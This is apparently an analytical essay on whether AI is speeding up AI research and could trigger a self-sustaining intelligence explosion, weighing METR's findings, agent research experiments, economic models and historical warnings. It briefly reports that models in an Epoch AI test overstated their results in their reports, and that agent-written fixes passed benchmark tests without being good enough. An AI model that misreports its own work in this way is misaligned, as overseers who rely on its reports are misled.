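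The main result is that an index combining a model's scores on many benchmarks has risen 1.9 times as fast for Anthropic's models since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR judged overall that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes METR as saying that it would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3.

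METR then asked what had caused the change. It was confident that the most obvious explanation, faster growth in the computing power used for training, was wrong. Its best guess was that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, though Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) stresses how uncertain METR was about that number. If Anthropic's rate of progress has doubled and AI is responsible for 80 per cent of the increase, then without AI's help the company would still be progressing about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR thought other causes had played a large part in late 2025 and that AI's share had grown since.

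METR treated the twelvefold reports as very weak evidence because staff had given them with little thought, in informal polls on Slack, the company's chat system. Even an accurate figure for one person would not apply to the whole company, where bottlenecks such as code review remain. The index is a useful check on the scale of such reports, since it showed the models improving about twice as fast while the staff building them felt twelve times as productive.

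METR's own estimate may be too high for several reasons. The index covers tasks that a computer or another model can grade, so progress on less tidy work may not have sped up as much. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that Anthropic's earlier progress may also have been unusually slow, which would make the recent rate look better. Naam adds that Anthropic spent part of this period catching up with its rivals, which is easier than breaking new ground. He cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs could explain much of the acceleration. METR's finding about training does not completely rule out this explanation, because a company can also hire more people or buy more computing power for experiments.

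OpenAI's figures are also a reason for caution. On its own version of the same kind of index, OpenAI's best models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025. That is only about a sixth more than the 14 points a year that Epoch AI, which created the original index, estimates the best models have gained since late 2024. The comparison is rough, partly because the earlier rate was already high. In an analysis of several measures, Epoch AI found a clear acceleration around the time companies began releasing reasoning models in 2024. But it would be odd for AI to double the speed of progress at one frontier company and hardly change it at another with similar tools, so some of Anthropic's gain may well be particular to Anthropic.

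But METR may have underestimated the effect if some growth rates were still rising when it stopped looking. Mowshowitz says that METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, so the researchers do not seem to have found only what they were looking for. Anthropic's public estimates had been lower. In August the company did not believe that AI had doubled the speed of its research, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026). METR saw a confidential version of the risk report containing that statement and concluded that the public version understated the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*.

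The greatest weakness, as Salvaggio complained, is that outsiders cannot check the reasoning in METR's report of about 100 pages, because Anthropic removed most of the key evidence. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, admitted that this makes the work harder to check, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Summaries of the benchmark results are public, so the case that progress sped up is fairly good, but the claim that AI caused most of the speed-up rests much more on METR's judgement.

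### When agents have to choose for themselves

A few experiments have tested whether AI can do research on its own. In an early one in 2025, the company Sakana AI had its system The AI Scientist-v2 write three papers from start to finish, then submitted them to a workshop at a machine-learning conference. One scored high enough for acceptance. That was a notable first, but workshops have lower standards than the main conferences, and the other two papers did not meet even the workshop's standards.

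Kirgis and colleagues set a harder test in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). They gave agents two research questions that human researchers had worked on but not yet published, so the agents could not have learned the answers in training. The agents had six days and $3,000 of credits for each question. They did all the engineering themselves, from writing the code to running the experiments, and produced a paper on each question. The researchers who had worked on the questions reviewed the papers and rejected both.

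Two papers are a very small sample. Reviewers who have spent months on a question may expect an answer like their own, and good human researchers often have papers rejected. Even so, the way the agents failed is informative, because they could carry out a research project but not one that experts in the subject thought worth publishing.

Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) used a test with a numerical score, which leaves less room for subjective judgement. Models had to invent a training method that worked as well as one that people had recently devised and the models had not seen. Each model could spend thousands of dollars on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 per cent. Both models wrote reports that overstated their results, so a company that relied on such reports would have to check every one.

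Newer models have since overtaken both. Epoch AI also tested two of these, which did better but already had information about the human method, so their results are weak evidence of whether models can invent such a method. They still did not fully solve the task, which suggests that coming up with the right idea was not the only difficulty. The test covers only one method, and a model might do much better on another.

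METR found a similar pattern in the NanoGPT speedrun, a contest in which volunteers compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Since May 2024 they have reduced the time from about 45 minutes to under two, in 82 steps. METR estimated that people need about 16 hours of work, worth roughly $2,500, to make the training 1 per cent faster. It then let six AI models try to improve on a recent record, with up to $10,000 each for computing and running costs. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that the best two were GPT-5.5, which made the training about 1 per cent faster, and Claude Opus 4.8, which made it about 1.5 per cent faster. The apparent gains of two older models turned out to be noise.

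On small budgets, the better models therefore cost no more than people, but they fell behind as spending rose. An agent that found one good trick for $2,000 did not find four more with another $8,000. The contest's maintainer thought about 70 per cent of the agents' ideas could in principle be used, though many were not very original. Skilled people had been refining the program for almost two years, so the models might have found more to improve in a newer, less polished project.

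### Good engineers who still need direction

These results are more consistent than they first appear, and they support the sceptics' point that a computer can check code but not whether a research question is good. An agent can work on a poor question for six days, with every program running correctly, and learn only from the reviewers that the answer was not interesting.

Even in engineering, AI agents can pass a test without doing good work. METR's *Notes* include a March 2026 finding that about half of the agent-written fixes that passed a standard benchmark's automatic tests were not good enough for the programs' maintainers to accept. The tests checked whether the code worked, but the maintainers also cared whether it was clear and fitted the rest of the project. Research has more of these unwritten standards than programming does, so we should expect agents to do worse at it than their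 benchmark scores suggest.

OpenAI's staff describe much the same division of labour, with the key ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra coming mostly from people. Researchers who worked on safety and on the later stages of training credited people with all the main ideas, although the models helped to carry them out. Those who worked on the first and largest stage of training had developed some solutions with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one said Codex had suggested important ideas. Another still felt better than AI at telling which ideas deserved attention, but was not at all sure this would last.

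AI can speed up research without having good ideas of its own. In the NanoGPT contest, the volunteers METR interviewed had spent most of their time on ideas that did not work. Suppose a team of researchers can test 100 ideas in a year, and five of them improve the model. If agents build and run the experiments, the same team may be able to test 200. If the extra ideas are as good as the rest, the team will find ten improvements instead of five, even though people thought of every idea. In practice, the gain will be smaller, because the team probably tested its most promising ideas first and needs computers for the extra experiments. OpenAI's researchers report that testing an experimental tool can now take one day instead of several.

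OpenAI also asked 101 members of its research staff what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months. The median answer was 40 per cent of the people on their team or, in a separate question, 30 per cent of the team's computing power. Taken literally, the first answer means that six people with agents do as much work as ten without them, so the agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive. The true figure would be lower if people in large teams slow each other down, since losing four people out of ten would then reduce output by less than 40 per cent. People who enjoy a tool may also exaggerate what they would give up for it when the question is hypothetical. But the answer is much closer to METR's estimate for Anthropic than to the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's own staff reported.

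The evidence supports claim 1 for engineering and the routine parts of research, but not yet for choosing problems and judging results. It also supports claim 2, although the size of the effect is uncertain and may differ between companies. The best available estimate is that AI has doubled the speed of progress at Anthropic. According to METR, this came mainly from AI assisting people, with some signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger part.

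So critics cannot refute the warnings just by showing that AI still cannot do research alone. METR made this point in May 2026 when it reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report. Anthropic had argued that the risk from automated research was low, based partly on a survey of its staff about what its models could do. METR replied that the survey was weak evidence and that the argument overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research well before it could do all of it. Six months later, METR judged that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed while people were still directing the work.

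## Whether automated research would keep speeding itself up

Claim 3 is that gains in the speed of progress would lead to further gains, so that progress would keep accelerating even if companies hired nobody and bought no more computers. A doubling in speed at one company would not by itself show this.

### The feedback loop in numbers

If a company's AI systems do all of its research and find a way to do the same work with half the computing power, the company can run twice as many copies of them on the same computers. This larger workforce then looks for the next improvement. The loop can still slow down, because the next improvement is usually harder to find.

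Economists express the balance as a single number, r, called the returns to research effort. It is the number of times software efficiency doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort, meaning all the research done so far. Doubling that total makes software about 2.8 times as efficient if r is 1.5, and about 1.7 times as efficient if r is 0.8.

For efficiency to double, the total has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/r). Each doubling therefore takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before. But the workforce is twice as large as it was at the same stage of the previous doubling, so each doubling lasts

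2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^−(1 − 1/r)

times as long as the one before. In the table, the first doubling takes 4.5 months, which is how often software improvements now double the efficiency of AI training, according to an estimate that Chan and colleagues use.

| r | Length of each doubling, compared with the one before | Tenth doubling | All ten doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.19 times as long | 21 months | 9.2 years |
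| 1 | the same | 4.5 months | 3.75 years |
| 1.5 | 0.79 times as long | 17 days | 1.6 years |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as efficient. At an r of 0.8, AI still reaches ten doublings, but each takes longer than the last. At 1.5, the formula taken literally fits infinitely many doublings into 22 months, which is impossible because computers have physical limits. So r must eventually fall below 1, and the model can describe only the period before that.

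Chan and colleagues use a slightly more general model with the same threshold at r = 1. In their supplement, r is λ/β, where λ measures how much faster progress gets when more researchers work at the same time, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. Each doubling takes 2^−(λ − β) times as long as the one before. The two formulas agree when λ is 1, that is, when twice as many researchers make progress exactly twice as fast.

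### Diminishing returns

Chan and colleagues take their values for r from *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025), which gives estimates for computer vision, reinforcement learning (training by trial and error) and language models. The central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9, with language models highest. The 90 per cent ranges are wide, at 0.7 to 2.1 for computer vision, 0.4 to 2.7 for reinforcement learning and 1.1 to 3.2 for language models.

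Chan and colleagues calculate that the pace of AI progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation if r stayed at the central values and nothing else got in the way. A year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks. They average the three fields to get a λ of 1.40 and a β of 1.01. But a λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. Ho and Whitfill themselves call values above 1 unrealistic, and economists normally assume less than 1 because researchers duplicate some of each other's work. With the same r, the tenfold rise would take about 23 months if λ were 1 and about 44 months if it were 0.5. Progress accelerates in all three cases, but how fast depends on λ, which nobody has measured well.

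The data behind r are weak too. Ho and Whitfill used the number of published papers in each field as a stand-in for research effort, and compared it with the average rate at which the field's software improved. A count of language papers leaves out work that language models borrowed from other fields, such as residual connections, a design inspired by computer vision research. Chan and colleagues add that computing power grew rapidly in the same years, so some of the apparent returns to research may have depended on bigger computers, which would make the true r lower. Most estimates also leave out improvements made after a model's main training run, and including them would raise r.

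A more recent estimate, from Tadepalli (2026) in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, puts r almost exactly at the threshold. It is based on how efficiently AI uses computing power when it runs, which determines how many automated researchers a company can have. This efficiency has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, while research staff have grown about 2.4-fold, so r is 1.07, with a plausible range from 0.45 to 2.52. For comparison, Tadepalli lists an earlier study of computer chess that found 0.83. The data don't justify confidence either way about whether diminishing returns would stop the process.

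### Computing power for experiments

The simple model leaves out the computers researchers need to test their ideas. Ho and Whitfill estimate, mainly from OpenAI's 2024 budget, that about two-thirds of research spending goes on computing and one-third on people. If computing and people contribute to progress in those proportions and the supply of computers is fixed, r has to be divided by three. That puts all of their estimates of r below 1, including the ones behind the tenfold projection.

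The division by three assumes that extra researchers can make up for scarce computing to a moderate extent. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure that extent from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their measure, the elasticity of substitution, is above 1 when plenty of one input can make up for a shortage of the other, and 0 when it can't at all. As computing got cheaper relative to salaries, the companies bought so much more of it that the elasticity came out at 2.58. But the largest models were also growing, so a full-scale experiment became more expensive relative to a researcher's time. When Whitfill and Wu counted full-scale experiments instead of raw computing power, the elasticity fell to about zero. In that case, an intelligence explosion through software alone would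 be very unlikely.

Their data cannot show which version is right. They have 27 observations, each for one company in one year. They also assume that every company always used a third as much computing for research as for training, because a news report gave that ratio for OpenAI in 2024. This is a particular problem for the second version, because it amounts to assuming that the number of full-scale experiments a company could run never changed.

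Forethought's *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?* replies that better algorithms have historically reduced the computing power each experiment needs, so a fixed stock of computers could run more and more experiments. This argument holds if small experiments can predict how large models will behave, as they already can in some cases. But if every test has to keep up with the largest models, the number of tests stays the same, because better algorithms also make those models effectively larger. Chan and colleagues regard the question as unsettled.

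Software progress may speed up a lot even if computing power is scarce. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, a post by Davidson of Forethought, uses a standard formula in which researchers are a rather poor substitute for computers. With an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers and no extra computers, software progress would become about 30 times as fast and then stop accelerating. A year's progress at the old pace would then take about 12 days, though a sceptic could fairly say that the feedback had died out.

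### Data

Models learn from text and from people's demonstrations, and both could run short. Chan and colleagues report that the supply of internet text is growing too slowly to support even the current rate of progress beyond 2028. People may also struggle to demonstrate tasks that AI already does better than they do.

In mathematics and programming, companies have partly got round the shortage by letting models make many attempts and learn from the ones that pass an automatic check. AI research suits this method, since an agent can alter a training program, run it and see whether the model learns faster. Ho and Whitfill add that AI could filter existing data and write new practice problems. Automation might therefore continue past progress even if most of it came from better data.

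The method suits biology much less well, because checking a result there may require a slow and expensive experiment. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) therefore separates "narrow" capabilities, which help to improve AI, from "broad" ones, which matter elsewhere. AI could rapidly become better at AI research without becoming much better at designing drugs or running a company. Claim 3 would then be true in a limited sense, and dangers that depend on skill outside computing would arrive more slowly.

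### Tasks that resist automation

If people still have to do a fifth of the work and nothing can make up for a shortage of it, the whole job can go at most five times as fast, however good AI becomes at the rest. The limit rises to ten times when people do a tenth of the work and to 100 times when they do a hundredth. It is also higher if a lot of automated work can partly make up for a lack of human work, for example when a team with mediocre judgement tests far more ideas. Tadepalli allows for this with an elasticity of substitution of 0.61 between tasks, at which a human share of one-fifth would permit a speed-up of as much as 62 times.

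How quickly the human share of the work shrinks matters more over time. Tadepalli estimates that each doubling of METR's time horizon removes about 60 per cent of the work that only people can do, and finds that automation is probably advancing about three times as fast as an explosion would require. An explosion also requires r for efficiency to be above 1, since otherwise a fixed number of automated researchers would be spread over more and more tasks. Both conditions held in 49 per cent of Tadepalli's simulations. In another 37 per cent, automation was fast enough but r was too low. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49 per cent as the probability of an explosion, and the model leaves out shortages of computing power for experiments and training.

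The estimate for automation is probably too high, because it treats the tasks that take people longest as the hardest for AI. An experienced researcher may need only ten minutes to see that an approach has failed. Salvaggio stresses that the agents in the experiment by Kirgis and colleagues did not change course even when their approach was obviously fruitless. If such judgements prove hard to automate, the human share could stop shrinking while the time horizon keeps doubling.

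### Long training runs

Training a frontier model can take three months or more, and adding researchers does not make the computers run faster. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026) calls the time needed for one round of improvement the generation time. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord shows that growth can approach infinity at a fixed date, as in the simple model when r is above 1, only if the generation time shrinks rapidly towards zero. If every round takes at least three months, even very clever researchers can complete at most four a year.

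Growth could still be extremely fast. Suppose four successive rounds in one year multiplied AI's efficiency by 2, 4, 8 and then 16. The total gain would be about a thousandfold, compared with about sixfold if efficiency doubled every 4.5 months. Nobody has shown that the gain per round could grow like that, but a minimum length for each round does not rule it out. Ord argues that growth can be faster than exponential without becoming infinite in a finite time, and that economists' usual equations obscure this possibility.

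Companies may also be able to shorten the rounds. They can improve a finished model repeatedly without training a new one from scratch, and more efficient training lets them reach a given level of ability sooner. Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence on the limits of either method.

### The strength of the loop today

Cunningham and colleagues have roughly estimated whether the feedback already sustains itself, using Epoch AI's index of benchmark scores to measure AI's capabilities. By their calculation, progress would keep accelerating without more people or computers if each one-point gain on the index made AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. They estimate that the actual figure has been about 9 per cent since coding agents appeared, so the gains would currently dwindle if companies stopped adding staff and computing power.

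The 9 per cent comes from what engineers say about their own productivity, and METR's trials found that such reports can be badly inflated, so the true figure may be further below the threshold. But Cunningham and colleagues see ample evidence that the figure has been rising. Two of them called the calculation "very loose" in a note published by METR (2026). They had considered all the main bottlenecks and did not find the evidence for any of them overwhelming, so they could not rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

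### Thorstad's case against a singularity

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad (2024) gives five reasons to doubt that self-improving AI will soon be hundreds or thousands of times as intelligent as people. Chan and colleagues make a weaker claim, and some of Thorstad's reasons work only against the stronger one.

Thorstad starts from the premise that growth very rarely keeps accelerating over such a range, so nobody should believe that it will without very strong evidence. World population grew exponentially or faster for much of the twentieth century, and a model published in 1960 predicted that it would become infinite by 2026. The United Nations now projects that it will level off at around 11 billion. The premise is sound, and it is a reason to doubt that r will stay at 1.5 indefinitely. But population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in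 1975, and growth that stops far short of infinity can still change the world. The warnings of September 2026 depend on only a few years of very fast progress.

Good ideas also get harder to find. Each billion dollars of research led to more than 40 approved drugs in the United States in the 1950s, but fewer than one by the 2000s. Thorstad's example from computing is Moore's law, the doubling of transistors on a chip about every two years. By 2014, keeping up that pace took 18 times as much research as in 1971.

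The premise is true, but Moore's law is a poor example for a sceptic. Over those 43 years the number of transistors doubled about 21 times while research effort doubled only about four times, which gives an r of roughly 5. The research figures include spending on equipment, so r for labour alone would be lower. If better chips had automatically supplied more chip designers, progress would have accelerated dramatically. Ideas getting harder to find would stop an explosion only if it pushed r below 1, and they can get much harder to find without doing that.

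Thorstad's third premise is that one bottleneck is enough to slow growth. If nine-tenths of an algorithm's steps get faster and the rest do not, the algorithm can become at most ten times as fast. That is correct, and it is a good reason to doubt that AI will quickly become unimaginably capable. But at ten times today's pace, AI would make a decade of progress in a year, which is an intelligence explosion as Chan and colleagues define it. A bottleneck would have to limit progress much more than the one in Thorstad's example to show that their warning is overblown.

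Physical limits will certainly matter at some point. The smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and new chip factories cost billions of dollars. But these limits apply mainly to hardware, and the loop in question runs on software. Thorstad suspects that well-studied algorithms may also be close to the best possible. Cunningham and colleagues report that between 2019 and 2026, better algorithms cut the computing power needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2, an early language model, by a factor of 700. Algorithms were therefore far from their limits in 2019, though this does not show how much room is left.

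Finally, Thorstad argues that intelligence grows much more slowly than the resources used to produce it. Exponential increases in computing power have brought only linear gains in chess, Go, weather forecasting and protein folding. Chips have 33 million times as many transistors as in 1972, but few people would call computers 33 million times as intelligent. This is Thorstad's best argument, because it exposes a gap in the models above. They mostly show how a company could get more or cheaper AI workers, and assume that this is as good as getting smarter ones. Ord calls the result a "labour explosion", and Ho and Whitfill say that infinitely many copies of GPT-2 would have little effect on the world.

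The argument from chess is less convincing because chess ratings are logarithmic. Each 400-point gain multiplies a player's odds of winning by ten, so a steady rise in rating is an exponential rise in the odds. Thorstad also challenged opponents to name a plausible measure of performance that had grown exponentially, and said nobody had. METR published its time horizons the following year, and they have grown exponentially since. However, Tadepalli cites an estimate that only about 46 per cent of that growth came from better algorithms and the rest from more computing power.

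Thorstad concludes that defenders of the hypothesis have not met their burden of proof, and this was fair to the arguments he examined. Bostrom, for example, inferred from Moore's law that improvement gets easier as machines get better, but he assumed that research effort had stayed roughly constant when it had grown enormously. The later estimates of r avoid this mistake by dividing progress by the growth in effort. They make a period of self-sustaining acceleration a serious possibility, though they are not the extraordinary evidence that Thorstad asks for.

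### Measurements that would decide the matter

The most useful figure to know would be the rate at which AI software gets more efficient. Tadepalli calculates that knowing it exactly would remove 45 per cent of the uncertainty about an explosion, while knowing everything else would remove 24 per cent. None of the simulations with the slowest fifth of efficiency growth led to an explosion, while 85 per cent of those with the fastest fifth did. Existing estimates of the rate differ by a factor of ten. If efficiency doubles every 4.5 months, as Chan and colleagues assume for training, and Tadepalli's figure for the growth of research staff is right, r is about 2 instead of 1.07.

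Other measurements would test the bottlenecks. Ho and Whitfill suggest randomly giving researchers different computing budgets and comparing how many improvements they find. They also want to know whether improvements found in small models still work in large ones. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish much the same figures that Chan and colleagues would require them to report.

| Measurement | Result that would support claim 3 | Result that would count against it |
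|---|---|---|
| Growth in efficiency, compared with growth in research effort | Efficiency grows clearly faster | Efficiency grows more slowly |
| Improvements found on small, randomly assigned computing budgets | Nearly as many as on large budgets | Far fewer |
| Improvements from small models, tried in the largest | Most still work | Most disappear |
| Share of research that only people can do | Keeps shrinking | Levels off |
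| Time between one generation of models and the next | Keeps getting shorter | Stays at several months |

A company could track most of these from its own records, but testing small improvements in the largest models would require a full training run, which only a few companies can afford. An outside researcher could run the experiment with random budgets on a small scale, though the result might not hold for the largest models.

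## Which past cases are a fair comparison

Companies have published few of these measurements, so both camps argue from history. Sceptics cite warnings about new technologies that did not come true, and note that computers have helped design better computers for decades without runaway progress. People who take the warnings about AI seriously cite the physicist who foresaw the atomic bomb years before most of his colleagues. These comparisons can all be accurate and still lead to very different estimates.

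### The outside view

*Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (Kahneman and Lovallo, 1993) argues from psychological research that people tend to treat every problem as unique. They take what the paper calls an inside view, imagining how their own plan will unfold and neglecting how similar plans turned out. This usually makes their forecasts too optimistic. Taking an outside view means forecasting from the record of similar cases and setting aside the details of the case at hand.

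Daniel Kahneman once belonged to a team that was writing a school textbook on decision-making and expected to finish in about two years. One member, a curriculum expert called Seymour Fox, then recalled that about 40 per cent of comparable teams had never finished and that the others had taken at least seven years. The team took eight years. In an extract in McKinsey Quarterly, Kahneman calls the accuracy of that comparison a fluke, and says that an outside view gives a rough idea of the answer "if the reference class is properly chosen". A reference class is the group of past cases a forecaster uses to find the base rate, which is how often the outcome occurred.

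The method works well for large construction projects because there are many similar ones. Bent Flyvbjerg built a database of them that planners have used to correct estimates for the Edinburgh tram and London's Crossrail. Demand forecasts for new railways, for example, are typically 51 per cent too high, according to *The outside view*.

### Every case belongs to many classes

No such database exists for warnings about AI. The warnings of September 2026 count as popular fears about technology, since most of the public shares them, but also as scientists' warnings about their own field, companies' statements about their own products, and predictions of the end of the world. Each class has a different base rate, and the method includes no rule for choosing among them. Philosophers call this the reference class problem.

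Hájek argues, in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, that treating a probability as a personal degree of belief instead of a frequency does not avoid the reference class problem, because every leading interpretation of probability faces some version of it. A person who consults only their own beliefs still has to decide which similarities matter. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* finds that statistical tools can reduce the problem when somebody makes a great many predictions at once, but cannot solve it for a single case.

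A simple formula shows how much depends on the choice. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace proposed a rule of succession for estimating the chance of an event from its past record. If *s* of *n* past cases ended in disaster, the estimated chance for the next case is

(s + 1) ÷ (n + 2).

The rule adds two imaginary cases to the record, one that ended in disaster and one that did not, so that a short run of luck does not produce an estimate of exactly zero. The counts below are invented for illustration.

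| Reference class | Cases | Disasters | Estimate for the next case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popular fears of new technology | 20 | 0 | 5% |
| The same, plus 20 more forgotten scares | 40 | 0 | 2% |
| Scientists' warnings about their own field | 10 | 4 | 42% |
| The first and third lists combined | 30 | 4 | 16% |

Every row uses the same arithmetic, yet the highest estimate is more than 17 times the lowest. A sceptic can halve the estimate for popular fears by adding more old scares to the list. Reporting only the final percentage hides which past cases were chosen to produce it.

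A list of past disasters can't include human extinction, because nobody would be left to compile it. A clean record is therefore weaker reassurance about extinction than about, say, plane crashes. It is still some reassurance, because if new technologies often came close to killing everyone, we would expect history to contain many disasters in which a new technology killed a large part of humanity, and it contains few.

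### Popular fears of new technology

In the nineteenth century some people feared that railway travel would damage passengers' nerves and minds. More recently, many feared that mobile phones would cause brain tumours, but large studies have not supported this. Lists of such fears make alarm about technology seem nearly always misplaced.

Lists of past fears about technology tend to leave out the ones that came true, because people remember those as part of the history of public health rather than as popular fears. In the 1920s, for example, doctors and newspapers warned that lead in petrol would poison people. Companies sold leaded petrol for decades anyway, and it did poison people. A fair list would include every widespread fear of a new technology, whether or not it came true, so it would contain some disasters.

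We learn little about a technology by grouping past cases according to who was afraid. The public feared railways because it was unfamiliar with speed, while much of its fear of AI came after the people building the technology had said it was dangerous. If a fear spreads from experts to the public, the public's alarm adds little evidence either way, and the experts' reasons need checking.

### Scientists who warned about their own field

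The physicist Leó Szilárd patented the nuclear chain reaction in 1934, more than four years before anyone discovered nuclear fission, and expected it could produce extremely powerful bombs. MIRI's *New report* (2015) summarises Katja Grace's research into how far he foresaw and reduced the danger. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has long warned about AI and had an obvious interest in a success story. Szilárd correctly predicted bombs thousands of times more powerful than existing ones, and saw that they could matter in a war with Germany.

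Other scientists showed little interest in Szilárd's warnings for at least five years, partly because the physics seemed speculative, according to AI Impacts' *Examples of early action on risks* (2016). The British War Office declined to keep the patent secret, but the Admiralty later agreed to. In 1939 and 1940 Szilárd persuaded many physicists and journal editors to hold back sensitive results, until Frédéric Joliot-Curie published a paper that prompted several countries to start weapons programmes. Grace concludes that Szilárd's efforts probably slowed the German project, but this may have made little difference because the project fell far behind for other reasons.

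Even this famous case is hard to score. Szilárd was right that an atomic bomb could be built, and American atomic bombs killed well over 100,000 people in 1945. But the disaster he most feared, a German bomb, never happened. Someone compiling a list could reasonably record the warning as right or wrong, depending on whether they were judging what it said about the technology or about its consequences.

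A warning from biologists turned out much better. By 1974 they could join DNA from different species, and some feared this might make harmless microbes dangerous. In July a group led by the biochemist Paul Berg called for a pause in certain experiments until scientists could assess the hazards. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* calls this pause the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science, and says everyone observed it. In February 1975 about 150 scientists met at Asilomar in California, along with lawyers and journalists, and agreed that the research should resume under strict guidelines.

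The fear of recombinant DNA was exaggerated. Thirty years later, Berg (2004) wrote in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA* that those who had seen no risk at all were now generally thought to have been right. Scientists had carried out hundreds of millions of experiments, many of them inconceivable in 1975, without any documented harm to public health. Genes also turned out to move between species in nature, so one of the feared mechanisms was not new. Strict precautions cannot explain three decades of safety, because governments relaxed the rules within a few years.

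Berg nevertheless regards Asilomar as a success. The pause lasted about seven months, the field flourished afterwards, and the public trusted scientists who had raised the alarm against their own interests. In terms of the break-even example, the pause was a small sacrifice to guard against a danger of unknown size. Berg doubted that the same approach would work for later controversies involving economic self-interest, and AI is one of these.

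OpenAI issued a similar warning about its language model GPT-2 in February 2019. It withheld the largest version for fear that people would use it to produce fake news and spam, and released larger versions in stages until November. It found no strong evidence of misuse, and critics called the episode a publicity stunt. Amodei and Clark both worked at OpenAI at the time, which makes this an unusually close comparison with the present warnings. Although OpenAI was wrong about GPT-2, it correctly predicted the kind of harm, as people have since used more capable models to produce fake news and spam on a large scale.

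These three warnings are too few to give a reliable rate, and the estimate also depends on how they are scored. If only Szilárd was right, the rule of succession gives the next warning a 40 per cent chance of being right. Counting GPT-2 as an early but correct warning raises this to 60 per cent, and counting all three as false alarms lowers it to 20 per cent.

### Warnings that led to prevention

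A warning that leads to effective precautions can look overblown afterwards, because a prevented disaster and an imaginary one both leave nothing to see.

In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons, gases then common in spray cans and refrigerators, would destroy the ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light. Scientists reported a large hole in the layer over Antarctica in 1985, and two years later governments agreed to phase the gases out. The ozone layer is slowly recovering. Molina and Rowland are not remembered as alarmists, because measurements confirmed both the mechanism and the early damage before the precautions took effect.

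The millennium bug is a more doubtful case. Many computer programs stored years as two digits and might have treated 2000 as 1900. Companies and governments spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and very little went wrong on 1 January 2000. Programmers had found and corrected many real faults, so some of the money certainly prevented failures. But countries that spent far less also had few problems, which suggests that some of the work was unnecessary. That comparison is imperfect, because those countries depended less on computers and benefited from software that others had repaired.

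Sometimes nobody can make even a rough comparison. Between 1968 and 1972, engineers at Sandia National Laboratories redesigned parts of American nuclear weapons to make them safer in fires and plane crashes. We cannot know how many accidental explosions this prevented, if any.

How to count prevented disasters depends on the question. Suppose that precautions prevented disaster in two of the six quiet cases among the ten illustrative scientists' warnings. The estimate stays at 42 per cent if we want to know what will happen when people respond to a new warning about as well as they did to earlier ones. It rises to 58 per cent if we want to know what would happen if everybody ignored the warning, because those two cases then count as disasters. Critics who ask whether the danger is real need the higher figure, since people usually take precautions only when they believe a warning.

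Anyone whose prediction fails can claim that precautions prevented the disaster, so the claim needs evidence. The evidence supports it for ozone depletion, where scientists could measure the damage, but not for recombinant DNA, where experiments stayed safe after governments relaxed the rules. For AI, the most useful evidence would come from comparing companies that take different precautions, studying minor incidents such as the July attack on Hugging Face, and checking whether such incidents become rarer when companies tighten their controls.

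### Earlier tools that sped up research

Critics of claim 3, that the speed-up feeds on itself, can draw on different cases, such as chip design. In 1971 Intel engineers drew the layout of a microprocessor with about 2,300 transistors largely by hand. Today's chips have tens of billions, and nobody could design one without software that runs on earlier chips. So better chips have helped make better chips for half a century, which is recursive self-improvement in the loose sense. Progress was very fast, but it did not accelerate out of control, and the industry needed more and more researchers to keep up with Moore's law.

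The economist Robin Hanson cites Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 to build computer tools that would help his team build better tools, and then led a skilled team that did so for years. In 1968 the team demonstrated the mouse, video conferencing and linked documents like those on today's web. In the early 1970s Engelbart lost most of his funding and the team dispersed. Hanson writes in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) that the tools did not seem to make the team radically productive, even at improving its tools. He thinks a useful tool requires thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

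Eliezer Yudkowsky, Hanson's opponent in that debate, worked at MIRI and had been warning about self-improving AI for years. He replied that what matters is how quickly a group's output becomes an input to its next round of work. A better computer mouse helps an engineer a little, whereas a better brain improves everything the brain does. He thought this explained why Engelbart's tools hadn't let him take over the world, as better brains had let humans do.

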